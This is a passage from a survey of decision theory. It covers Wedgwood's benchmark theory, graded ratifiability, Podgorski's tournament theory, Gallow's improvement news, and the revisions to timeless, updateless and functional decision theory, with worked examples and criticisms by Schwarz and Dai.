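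Some of the theory's other two-option verdicts are harder to accept. In one of Wedgwood's own examples, the agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. If a reliable predictor expected her to take Left, Left contains $100 and Right contains $120. If it expected her to take Right, Left contains $1,000 and Right contains $500. People who take Right almost always get $500, and people who take Left almost always get $100. Benchmark theory recommends Left, which scores −10 to Right's −250, because someone who takes Right would usually have got $500 more by taking Left. Wedgwood accepts this verdict, but he reports that many of the philosophers he asked did not.

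Schwarz's blog post *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* gets a similar result from the psychopath button. Suppose that pressing is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and that only psychopaths press. Pressing scores −45 and not pressing scores −5. If the 10 is raised to 100, pressing still scores −45 but not pressing drops to −50, so the theory recommends pressing. Anyone who thought Paul shouldn't press because it would almost certainly kill him will probably still think so, since he would get the 100 only if he weren't a psychopath.

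### A worthless third option

Suppose Mary could also swallow a pill that is agonising for people with the lesion and slightly unpleasant for everyone else. Taking it is worth −3,000 if she has the lesion and −1 if she doesn't. Shooting and refraining both dominate taking the pill. Let her credence that she has the lesion, given that she takes the pill, be 0.1.

The benchmark is now −1,010 with the lesion and 3 without it:

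Score(shoot) = 0.8 × 980 + 0.2 × 7 ≈ 785

Score(refrain) = 0.1 × 1,010 + 0.9 × (−3) ≈ 98

The pill scores about −203, so the theory does not recommend taking it. But adding the pill as an option changes the recommendation from refraining to shooting.

The pill lowers the benchmark in the lesion state by 995, which raises the scores of shooting and refraining equally in that state. The formula then multiplies this gain by 0.8 for shooting but only 0.1 for refraining. In effect, shooting gets credit for being evidence that Mary is in the state where the pill would have been dreadful. This is a strange new way of managing the news, which the theory's principle was meant to prevent. CDT avoids it because it gives each state the same weight for every option.

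Wedgwood saw this problem. He points out that at almost any moment we could give all our money to the politician we most despise, and that the mere availability of such acts shouldn't affect what it is rational to do. He therefore leaves out of the average any option that the agent is virtually certain she will never choose, and any option that another dominates, even weakly (the other is never worse and sometimes better). The second exclusion removes the pill.

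Slightly altered cases get around the restriction. Briggs (2010) pointed out in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* that the irrelevant option needn't be dominated. If we add a one-in-a-million state in which the pill is slightly better than anything else, nothing dominates the pill, but the scores barely change and the theory once again recommends shooting. The other exclusion doesn't apply either if Mary is unsure whether she will take the pill. As Schwarz says, we can't assume that agents are always certain they won't do anything irrational, because that would make the rest of decision theory redundant.

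Extra options can change the verdict even if they aren't bad. Suppose Mary has four identical guns, giving her four ways of shooting and one of refraining, and each way of shooting is the same evidence about the lesion as before. The benchmarks become −24 and 8. Each way of shooting scores −4.4 and refraining scores −4.8, so whether she should shoot Alfred now depends on how many guns she owns. This happens even though no option dominates another and there is none that she would obviously never take.

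Gupta's smoker is also a problem for benchmark theory. On the numbers used earlier, the benchmarks are 5 for each smoker's lesion and 1/3 for the non-smoker's. Cigars and cigarettes each score 0, and giving up both scores about 0.67. Benchmark theory therefore recommends giving up both, the same verdict that led Egan to reject lexical ratificationism.

### Should added options ever matter?

Wedgwood also had a more general reply. Many decision theorists accept the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, on which adding an option should never change the ranking of the others. He rejects it, since his whole idea is that rational choice depends on how the available options compare, and a different set of options is a different situation. He gives an example that he thinks should not trouble anyone:

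| | State 1 | State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box A | $0 | $900 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 |

Choosing A or B is 90% evidence for state 2, and choosing C is 90% evidence for state 1. When only two boxes are available, the theory recommends A over B, B over C, and C over A. So whatever it recommends when all three are available, it must reverse one of these recommendations.

The example is more troubling than he allows. Under his theory, an agent offered only A and B should take A, which pays $810 on average to those who choose it. If someone adds C, she should switch to B, which pays $200 on average, even though she isn't going to take C. She should switch because C weakly dominates A, so his exclusion rule removes A, and B then beats C.

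Schwarz has no objection to giving up the general principle. His complaint is that benchmark theory lets new options matter in cases where they plainly shouldn't, and that the exclusion rule covers up a deeper fault. In his main example, the agent can press a red button, a green button or neither. Her twin faces the same choice in another room, and she is confident that they will choose alike. Her payoffs are:

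| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Press green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Press neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

Pressing neither pays $60 for certain, more than green pays in any column. Without the exclusion rule, red scores −35, green −30 and neither −40, so the theory recommends green, which will almost certainly pay nothing. The exclusion rule removes green, but Schwarz asks what entitles Wedgwood to discard an option that his own formula ranks first. Ignoring dominated options would be fine if the formula never favoured them. Podgorski remarks in *Tournament Decision Theory* that EDT with the same exclusion rule would recommend two-boxing, but nobody would think that EDT had then explained why two-boxing is rational.

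Removing the green option doesn't help the agent either. Of the two that remain, pressing red scores −27.5 and pressing neither scores −70, so she should press red, and she will almost certainly get $5.

### Graded ratifiability

With only two options, there is a simpler way to think about all this. Write U_A(B) for the causal expected utility that B would have if the agent learned that she had chosen A. Ordinary ratifiability asks whether A beats B on the supposition that she has chosen A. David Barnett's *graded ratifiability* asks by how much:

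d(A) = U_A(A) − U_A(B)

The option with the higher d is preferable. For Mary, d(shoot) is −22 and d(refrain) is −6, so neither option is ratifiable, but refraining comes much closer. These values are twice the benchmark scores of −11 and −3, because the average of two options' values is halfway between them. Benchmark theory and graded ratifiability are therefore the same rule when there are two options.

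The idea must be a natural one, because Pruss (2025) rediscovered it in *More decision theory stuff* before learning that Barnett had proposed it first. In Pruss's example, a nearly perfect predictor has put $100 in whichever of two opaque boxes it expected the agent to take. The agent has evidence that she is 75% likely to take box A. Under CDT, A is worth about $75 and B about $25, so she should take A even if she has to pay a $10 fee to do so. Pruss thinks paying is pointless, since the agent will almost certainly get the $100 either way. Graded ratifiability also favors B, with a score of about 110 against about 90 for A.

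The rule achieves this by ignoring her prior credences. Podgorski, who starts from the same two-option rule, counts this as an advantage, because an agent's predictions about her own choice seem a poor basis for making it. That seems right for Pruss's boxes, but the rule goes wrong in the popcorn problem. On the earlier numbers, d(go) is 10 − (−5) = 15 and d(stay) is 0 − (−10) = 10, so under the rule the woman should go to a counter that she has strong reason to think is empty.

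In the boxes case, she bases her opinion about where the money is on a guess about what she will do, whereas in the cinema case she bases her guess about what she will do on her evidence about the popcorn. A rule that uses only the probabilities of states given options can't take this difference into account.

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with a platitude: it is always permissible to choose an option that you know to be your best. One of Podgorski's examples shows how such a conflict can arise. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars:

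| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take A | 10 | 1,000 |
| Take B | 0 | 1,001 |

Both options are ratifiable, and A wins by 10 to 1. If the predictor is infallible, an agent who takes B knows that she is taking the better option and will have over a million dollars. Yet under the rule, she ought to have taken A.

Podgorski is prepared to defend this verdict. He also mentions a weaker rule that permits both options whenever both are ratifiable. That rule is consistent with Spencer's platitude here, but it would also permit paying Pruss's fee, and it still wouldn't require the woman in the cinema to stay in her seat.

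### Why a third option causes so much trouble

Barnett did not turn graded ratifiability into a full theory of what to do, and Pruss couldn't see how to extend it beyond two options. A commenter suggested choosing the best ratifiable option. Pruss replied with a case much like Gupta's, in which the only ratifiable box pays $1 and the others pay about $100 to those who choose them.

Pruss added an argument that the $1 box is the wrong choice. He reduces the payoffs of the other two boxes so that one pays $51 and the other $50, except that both still pay nothing if the predictor expected the $1 box. The $51 box is now ratifiable, and it is the best ratifiable option. But if the $1 box was the right choice before, it should still be the right choice now, because the change only made its alternatives worse. This seems to me about as convincing as an argument against a ratifiability rule can be.

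The obvious extension is to add up how well each option does from every point of view, that is, on the supposition of each possible choice. Podgorski tests this on a version of the appointment with Death in which the man would much rather die at home in Aleppo than in Damascus:

| | Death expects Aleppo | Death expects Damascus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

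If Death expects the man in Aleppo, going to Aleppo is worse than going to Damascus by 900. If Death expects him in Damascus, going to Damascus is worse by 1,100. Aleppo has the smaller shortfall, so he should stay there. The row totals, 1,200 for Aleppo and 1,000 for Damascus, also favor Aleppo. Now suppose he could also go to Babylon, where Death's brother is certain to torture and kill him, for a utility of −500. If Death expects him to go to Babylon, Death takes a holiday in Aleppo. This possibility adds a column to the table, which raises the total for Aleppo by 100 to 1,300 and the total for Damascus by 1,000 to 2,000. Adding Babylon as an option therefore means that he should go to Damascus instead of staying in Aleppo.

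Podgorski then proves that no other way of adding up the values will help. Suppose a theory gives each option an overall score based on the values U_X(Y), and adding an option never changes how two others compare. Take any options A and B, and add an option C that is exactly as good as A both on the supposition that the agent chooses A and on the supposition that she chooses C. A and C tie in a direct comparison, so they must have the same overall score and compare in the same way with B. But we can choose any values to relate C to B, so values of this kind make no difference, and the comparison between A and B can depend only on U_A(A) and U_B(B). These are the options' evidential expected utilities, so the only sensible theory left is EDT. Briggs had already proved a related impossibility result by treating the options as voters.

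### Tournament decision theory

Podgorski avoids this problem by not giving options overall scores. His tournament decision theory instead compares every pair of options and uses the results to determine which options are permissible. A beats B if d(A) is greater than d(B), with both calculated as though A and B were the only options. An option that beats all the others is the only permissible one. If there is no such option, then in the version he uses for illustration, the permissible options are the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it, which mathematicians call the *top cycle*.

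Adding the pill no longer changes what Mary should do. Refraining beats shooting by −6 to −22 whatever else is available, and it also beats the pill. Extra guns make no difference, since refraining beats shooting with each of them. In Gupta's case, cigars and cigarettes tie, and each beats giving up both by 5 to 1, so the man may smoke either. In a case of Arif Ahmed's, the man hiding from Death can pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin choose his city. The theory correctly ranks tossing the coin above going to either city directly.

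Podgorski can also prove general limits on how badly the theory behaves. Adding an impermissible option never changes which other options are permissible. A dominated option is never obligatory, and it is permissible only if the option that dominates it is also permissible. These results follow from how the top cycle works, so he doesn't need to exclude silly options in advance.

The cost comes from cycles. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden described three crates that a perfectly reliable demon has filled:

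| | Demon expected A | Demon expected B | Demon expected C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Take C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. No option wins, so all three are permissible. If only A and B were available, A would be impermissible, so adding C makes A permissible. Podgorski thinks it is reasonable to permit all three options in such a puzzling case, and at least better than insisting on C, which Hare and Hedden take to be the causal theorist's answer. He suggests that this is about as bad as the theory's results get.

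Schwarz's buttons are a worse problem for tournament theory. Green beats red by −30 to −50, red beats pressing neither by −55 to −140, and pressing neither beats green because it dominates it. This is another cycle, so tournament theory permits all three options, including pressing green, which will almost certainly get the agent nothing when she could have had $60 for sure. Podgorski's guarantee still holds, since pressing neither is also permissible, but that will satisfy few people who found two-boxing compelling because it dominates. A stricter method of picking winners won't help, because, as Podgorski says, every such method treats a cycle of three as a three-way tie.

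The theory also has all the problems of the two-option rule. Under the theory, the woman in the cinema still goes for popcorn, and the agent in a case like Spencer's still isn't allowed to take the million.

### Gallow's improvement news

Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, starts from a similar thought. He agrees with EDT that agents should manage the news, but argues that under EDT they manage the wrong news. An act can be evidence about how much the world has already provided and about how much the act itself would improve things. On his view, the agent should ignore the first kind of evidence but not the second.

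In his version of the appointment with Death, surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If the man goes to Damascus, Death is there with 90% probability, but if he goes to Aleppo, Death is there with only 60% probability. Under CDT, he should go to Aleppo if he is less than 80% confident that he will, and to Damascus if he is more confident than that. In terms of improvement, choosing Aleppo indicates that he has done worse than he would have in Damascus by 2 (an expected 4 against 6), while choosing Damascus indicates that he has done worse than he would have in Aleppo by 8 (1 against 9). Aleppo is therefore the better choice, however confident he is beforehand that he will go there.

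With more than two options, Gallow's theory keeps some properties that benchmark theory lacks. Adding a duplicate of an existing option doesn't change its verdicts, so Mary's collection of guns wouldn't matter. An option that wins every pairwise choice also wins when all the options are available. But in some unusual cases the theory ranks a dominated act highest.

Gallow regards this as a virtue, because he thinks choosing a dominated act is intuitively rational in some decisions. Podgorski calls the same result a disaster when benchmark theory produces it, because the causal argument for two-boxing is that two-boxing dominates. Gallow would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he needs a reason other than dominance. His reason is that the good news one-boxing brings is only about what is already in the box, while the bad news is that the agent has made herself a thousand dollars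 worse off.

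## How were timeless, updateless and functional decision theory revised?

Wedgwood and Gallow wanted to change CDT's advice in cases like Mary's but keep its advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Another series of revisions starts from the view that one-boxing is rational and that a theory recommending two-boxing needs replacing. People who wanted to work out how an artificial agent should make decisions developed these revisions around 2009 on the discussion website LessWrong.

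Reliable prediction is plausible when the agent is a computer program, because a program can have exact copies and anyone with its source code can run it to see what it will do. A program may also be able to rewrite itself, which raises another objection to CDT. Suppose a CDT agent learns that a predictor will scan it tomorrow and then fill the boxes. Turning itself into a one-boxer today would cause the predictor to put the million in the box, so CDT recommends that the agent stop following CDT. *UDT1.01* (2024), the first in a series of technical posts on updateless decision theory, argues that work on a decision procedure is wasted if the agent will predictably replace it.

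### Choosing for every copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) treats a decision as the output of a computation that can run in more than one place. Two calculators that multiply 7 by 8 both show 56, though neither influences the other. If we suppose that 7 × 8 were 54, we should suppose that both would show 54. Similarly, a TDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her computation everywhere it runs.

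Yudkowsky spelled this out with the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. A CDT agent evaluates an option by setting her own act in the diagram and letting only the effects of that act change. Yudkowsky added a point for the output of the computation, with arrows to the agent's act and the prediction. A TDT agent sets that point instead of her act. If the predictor is 99% accurate, setting it to "one box" makes the million 99% likely, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 1% likely. EDT uses the same probabilities, so TDT, like EDT, recommends one-boxing.

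In the smoking lesion problem, TDT recommends smoking, like CDT and unlike EDT. The lesion gives Susan a craving but doesn't run her decision computation, so setting the computation's output to "smoke" leaves her credence that she has the lesion at 0.2.

When an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself, both players run the same computation. Both get 2 if it outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect", so she should cooperate. A near-copy is harder for TDT because the agent has to know to what extent the two players run the same computation, and Yudkowsky had no general way to measure that. An EDT agent needs only the probability that they will choose alike.

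### A deal after the coin has landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case that is harder for a one-boxer than Newcomb's problem. Omega, the usual LessWrong name for a trustworthy and very reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and it asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails. She will never meet Omega again. She learns of the arrangement only after the toss, so she could not have signed a contract penalising her for refusing.

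Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, while being disposed to refuse has an expected value of $0. After the toss, paying just costs $100. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem expects to receive $1 million, but someone who pays Omega knows that she will get nothing in return.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, and TDT's answer "seems undefined", although Yudkowsky argued for paying if the offer is going to recur. The trouble comes from updating on the coin. TDT lets the agent treat Omega's prediction as depending on her choice, because her computation runs inside that prediction. But the prediction earns her money only if the coin landed heads, and once she learns that it landed tails, she gives heads no credence. Paying then scores −100 and refusing scores 0.

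### Dropping the update

Yudkowsky was slow to publish TDT, so Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, put together an alternative from ideas in the forum. People later called it updateless decision theory (UDT), and its first version UDT 1.0. The agent is a program that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs the agent at one or more points. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule like this:

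EU(Y, given input X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is a complete history of how each world the agent cares about might run, and U(E) is the utility of that history. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would be the history if the agent returned Y on input X. The agent returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It uses X only to identify where in the world programs its output will have an effect. It doesn't discard the histories that X rules out, so the heads branch still has a weight of one half when Omega asks for the money.

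Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability *a*:

EU(pay) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × *a* × 10,000 = 5,000*a* − 50

EU(refuse) = 0.5 × (1 − *a*) × 10,000 = 5,000 − 5,000*a*

Paying is better whenever *a* is above 0.505.

Dai also showed how an agent can use evidence without updating. Balls are drawn without replacement from an urn holding five red and five white, and the agent is scored on how accurately it predicts each draw. Its input includes the earlier draws, and the best way to turn them into a prediction is to give the proportion of red among the remaining balls. After one red ball, the agent therefore gives the next a 4/9 chance of being red, as a Bayesian who updated would.

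In the mugging, though, the agent's choice oddly depends on how likely she once thought possibilities that she has since ruled out. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have *refused* to pay Omega. Let *p* be the prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. A disposition to pay is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a disposition to refuse is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. An agent whose prior for No-mega was higher than that should refuse Omega, even though she can now see that she has met Omega.

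### Two copies that have to differ

Early in 2010 Dai reported a fault in his own theory. Two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, one with input 1 and the other with input 2. Each has to output A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the outputs differ and nothing if they match. Their shared goal is to maximise their total.

Under UDT 1.0, the copy with input 1 scores A and B for that input alone, so M must estimate what the copy in the other room will output. A and B both score 10 if M treats the other output as independent and equally likely to be A or B, and both score 0 if M treats the two outputs as certain to match. The options tie either way, and since the copies break ties by the same rule, such as alphabetical order, both output A and get nothing.

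A different tie-breaking rule wouldn't fix the fault, because it also occurs without ties. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. She gets the sum she chooses only if a simulation shows that she would have made the same choice if the coin had landed the other way. She should obviously take $20. But if M gives more than a 2/3 chance that her counterpart would take $10, then $10 scores higher. *UDT1.01* explains the general problem by treating the versions of an agent in different situations as players in a game with shared payoffs. The players can get stuck on a set of choices that none of them could improve by changing only their own, even though all would gain if they changed together.

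Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose for all inputs at once. She scores every *mapping* f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

She finds the mapping with the highest score and then looks up the output it gives for the input she has received. In the case of the two rooms, there are four mappings:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | $0 |
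| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

The middle two rows tie, but the tie is harmless because both copies go through the same list and settle on the same row. If they settle on the first of the two, the copy with input 1 outputs A and the other outputs B. In the coin case, the mapping that takes $20 either way is clearly best. The verdict on counterfactual mugging stays the same, because only one input there calls for a decision.

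This requires an enormous amount of calculation. Suppose an agent sees one of two signals and picks one of two acts at each of ten steps. She could face about a thousand different situations, and the number of mappings from situations to acts has over 300 digits. *UDT1.01* points out that there is no general shortcut, because for any mapping one can describe a world that rewards that mapping and punishes every other. It reports that earlier research on UDT stalled at about this stage.

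### Whether UDT 1.0 needed the repair

McAllister argued in discussion that UDT 1.0 can already solve the problem of the two rooms, given a suitable M. Suppose that M assigns probability 1 to the other copy outputting B on input 1, and probability 1 to the other copy outputting A on input 2. The copy given input 1 then expects $20 from A and nothing from B, so it outputs A. The copy given input 2 expects the reverse, so it outputs B. Both predictions are correct, and the copies collect the money.

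Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had worked out the right answer himself and written it into M. The same method could "prove" that, for any problem, some UDT 1.0 agent makes the worst possible choice.

McAllister responded by putting conditions on M that don't mention the right choice. M should predict with certainty what would follow from each output. Its prediction for the actual output should be correct, and its predictions for the other outputs should match what would happen if someone intervened to change the output of a single run. He checked the possible Ms for the two rooms and found that two meet these conditions, one for each successful row of the table. Both earn the $20, so the designer still has to pick between them. He wasn't optimistic that the conditions would be enough in general.

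The coin case shows that his doubt was justified. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to the counterpart taking $10, whichever way the coin lands. The agent then expects $10 from taking $10 and nothing from taking $20, so she takes $10 in both situations. Her expectation is correct, and if someone changed just one of her two choices, she would get nothing. All of McAllister's conditions therefore hold, yet she earns half of what she could have had. So UDT 1.1 improves on UDT 1.0, at least until someone finds better conditions on M. But UDT 1.1 still relies on an M that nobody has specified, so Nesov's complaint applies to it too.

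### Functional decision theory and the transparent boxes

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) in a paper for academic philosophers. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Under FDT, the agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. Dai regards FDT as a variant of UDT, and FDT's treatment of observations is closer to UDT's than to TDT's, as TDT is usually read.

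In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the payoffs are the usual ones, but the agent can see whether the million is there. EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents once she has seen them. An FDT agent considers what would probably have happened if her decision function had a different output. If it returned "one box", the predictor would probably have foreseen this and put the million in, and if it returned "both boxes", the predictor would probably have left the box empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate and she would choose the same whatever she saw, each option gets the same score as it did with opaque boxes, and one-boxing scores higher. So she takes only the million, even though she can see that the $1,000 is also there. In the rare case where the predictor has made a mistake and the box is empty, she still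 takes only that box and gets nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that a single rule gives the verdicts they want in Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and the smoking lesion, with no adjustment from case to case. Compared with the history of ratifiability, that would be an advance, provided the rule is definite enough to give those verdicts by itself and its other recommendations are acceptable.

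### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and later set out his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his first case, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and she is certain she will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because she is already being blackmailed and nothing she does now can change that.

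FDT recommends refusing to pay Schwarz's blackmailer only if he almost never targets people who would refuse. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, that he always targets people who would pay, and that he mistakenly targets people who would refuse with probability *e*. A function that outputs "pay" then costs $1, and one that outputs "refuse" costs $1,000,000*e* on average, so FDT recommends refusing only if *e* is below one in a million. Schwarz is entitled to stipulate such a blackmailer, but if the blackmailer were slightly less accurate, an FDT agent would pay too. If the demand were $100,000, FDT would recommend refusing at any error rate below 10%. A blackmailer who meets that standard is much easier to imagine, but refusing to pay him also seems less crazy.

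A defender of FDT, whose reply came up in the comments on the post, questions whether the agent can assume she is being blackmailed. The blackmailer predicts her choice by imagining what she would do, and everything in the description of the case also fits the imagined person. If she refuses, she is probably that imagined person. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He also sees no argument that how a situation came about should affect what one does in it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other would accept.

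In Schwarz's other main case, which has no predictor, a man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children. Refusing to pay the blackmailer is at least part of a policy that keeps most of its followers out of trouble, but in this family every generation that follows FDT is miserable. Schwarz blames the way FDT evaluates an option, which is to suppose that FDT recommends it to anyone facing the choice, including the father as well as the son.

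Schwarz also thinks that changing what agents care about is a simpler way to design them to resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins. A CDT agent who minds her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will stay silent. One with enough pride will expose the blackmailer even though this harms her, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. These agents still follow CDT's rule and will still two-box, but Schwarz points out that Newcomb's problem hardly ever comes up. That might satisfy a designer, but it is less help to someone who wants to know what a selfish agent should do.

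### Levinstein and Soares's defence

Of the published defences of FDT, philosophers are most likely to have read *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), by Ben Levinstein and Soares. They argue that EDT and CDT each go wrong in some cases, and that FDT gets both sets of cases right.

The case against CDT uses an asymmetric version of the appointment with Death. The man values his life at $1,000 and can stay in Damascus for nothing or flee to Aleppo for $1. Death, a perfect predictor, has already chosen the city where he predicts the man will be. On CDT, if the man expects to stay, fleeing looks better by $999, but once he expects to flee, staying looks better by $1,001. On FDT, Death's prediction depends on the same function as the man's choice, so the man dies in either city and should stay to save the dollar.

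EDT also gets that case right, so Levinstein and Soares use a different one against it. An honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter if and only if either her house has termites or she will pay on reading the letter, but not both. With the figures in *UDT1.01*, the chance of termites is 1%, the damage would cost $10,000, and the payment is $100. Once she has the letter, paying means that there are no termites, so EDT scores paying at −100 and refusing at −10,000. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. People who would pay lose $199 on average, compared with $100 for people who would refuse, because they have termites just as often and also get the letter and pay whenever they don't. FDT therefore recommends refusing, and so does CDT.

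These cases make FDT look less eccentric, since it agrees with one of the two established theories each time. That defence doesn't cover the $1 blackmail, where both EDT and CDT recommend paying. The cases also won't convince everyone that CDT needs replacing. Schwarz says he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad verdict, and he suspects that committed evidentialists feel the same about EDT.

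### Supposing that a function had a different output

TDT, UDT and FDT all require the agent to consider what would follow if a particular computation had a different output. But a computation's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's function in fact returns "one box", supposing that it returns "both boxes" is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible, and the usual term in this literature is *logical counterfactuals*. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know how to compute probabilities under them. Levinstein and Soares agree that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and an account of when two algorithms are similar enough to count. Dai's formula has the same gap, hidden inside M.

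The gap matters because a contradiction implies everything. If the agent may infer whatever follows from a false supposition, as in a mathematical proof, then, as Schwarz observes, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty, and it would also contain a million, and a round square. The agent needs a way of supposing the falsehood that keeps some of its consequences and drops the rest. Her credences will then not be ordinary probabilities, because she will be certain of basic arithmetic while also accepting something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear how supposing a different output in one problem should affect FDT's outputs in others. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If returning A in the first would change what it returns in the second, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

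Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A. This supposition involves nothing impossible, and it would hold the father's decision fixed. It would also work for Newcomb's problem, since the predictor responds to what kind of agent she is. It is less clear that it would justify cooperating with a twin, because the twin is a separate person, and supposing that one twin is a cooperator doesn't obviously make the other one too. This is presumably why Yudkowsky and Soares preferred a supposition about the function, which both twins share. But the son shares the function with his father, so the supposition that makes it rational for the twins to cooperate also makes the son treat his father's decision as depending on his own.

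People on LessWrong have tried to fill the gap. One suggestion is to compare the proofs of rival conditionals, such as "if my program returned A, the other would return A" and "if my program returned A, the other would return B", and to accept the one with the shorter proof. But the length of a proof depends on which theorems one may assume without proof, so two agents could disagree about what depends on what without either being mistaken. Dai hoped instead for something closer to EDT, in which an agent who is uncertain about mathematics conditions on her own output, whereas FDT has her intervene on it as in Pearl's diagrams. Without an agreed method, authors usually decide by intuition what depends on the agent's function in each case. This weakens the claim that FDT needs no adjustment, because authors may make some of the adjustments when they describe the problem.

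### Dai's list and the work since

In 2023 Dai suggested that MIRI had been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists seven problems that, before he mostly stopped working on the subject, he had hoped he or others would solve. One is logical counterfactuals. A related problem is that UDT assumes an agent who can read its own source code and inputs. Humans can't do this, so it is unclear how they should reason about whether their choices depend on the same computation as someone else's.

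Two of the problems are about values. Most people have *indexical* values, meaning they care about what happens to themselves in particular. Someone who is about to be copied may want both future copies to do well, but afterwards each copy will put itself first, so her values conflict over time. UDT avoids this by giving the agent a utility function over whole histories, which leaves out the selfishness that people have. UDT also replaces the question of how likely one is to be a particular observer among many with the question of how much one cares about each of them. Dai doubts whether this is right, and asks where such preferences would come from.

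The remaining three concern other agents. Dai finds game theory between UDT agents generally more confusing than between CDT agents. One specific difficulty is the *commitment race*, in which each side gains by committing first to a tough position, so both have a reason to commit before they have thought things through. When agents predict each other, committing "first" can mean committing after fewer steps of reasoning rather than at an earlier time.

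The last problem is about mixed populations. Suppose most agents follow TDT or UDT, a proportion *c* follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. They are paired at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, and *c* below one half, the majority do best by cooperating and average 2 − 2*c*. The CDT agents defect and average 3 − 2*c*. The minority therefore always averages 1 more, although everyone would be worse off if the majority copied it. Dai asks what this implies. As far as he knew in 2023, nobody had a definitive solution to any of the seven problems.

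*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a later proposal, keeps the practical recommendations but explains them by something like cooperation with one's past self, which its author doesn't count as part of decision theory. That may make paying Omega easier to accept, but it leaves open what depends on an agent's choice. *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, also later, describes a case in which considering what depends on the agent's choice gives a different answer from considering what to commit to. An agent learns that the predictor ran the agent's own code on the same input, so one-boxing seems right. But the predictor picked that code at random, and the programmer, who had no influence over the pick, would have earned more by writing a program that always takes both boxes.

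In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies when a desirable property of an agent "tiles", meaning it persists as the agent modifies itself or builds successors. This question is related to the earlier worry that a CDT agent would rewrite itself. Demski argues that a property usually doesn't tile in isolation, because the argument that it persists relies on other properties of the agent, which must also persist.

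*UDT1.01* tries to turn UDT into an algorithm that could run on a computer. It attributes the lack of progress to attempts to cover every conceivable environment at once. Under UDT 1.1, the agent's prior must contain from the start everything the agent needs to know about how its environment responds to its policy, and nobody has explained how that knowledge gets there. As a remedy, the series proposes considering only environments simple enough for an agent to learn about. It looks in particular for environments in which the effect of one choice doesn't depend on what the agent would do elsewhere, because there the agent can choose one act at a time, much as in UDT 1.0. Dai's two rooms are not such an environment, since whether A is a good output in one room depends entirely on the output in the other.

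## Must an apparent counterexample be answered by changing the theory?

Wedgwood, Podgorski and Dai responded to counterexamples by writing new rules, but many causal theorists think that Egan's cases don't require one. Anyone who uses a case to object to a theory must claim both that the theory gives a certain verdict and that the verdict is wrong. Defenders of CDT have denied one or the other of these claims about Egan's cases, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred and Paul is deciding whether to press a button that would kill all psychopaths.

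### Letting Mary finish deliberating

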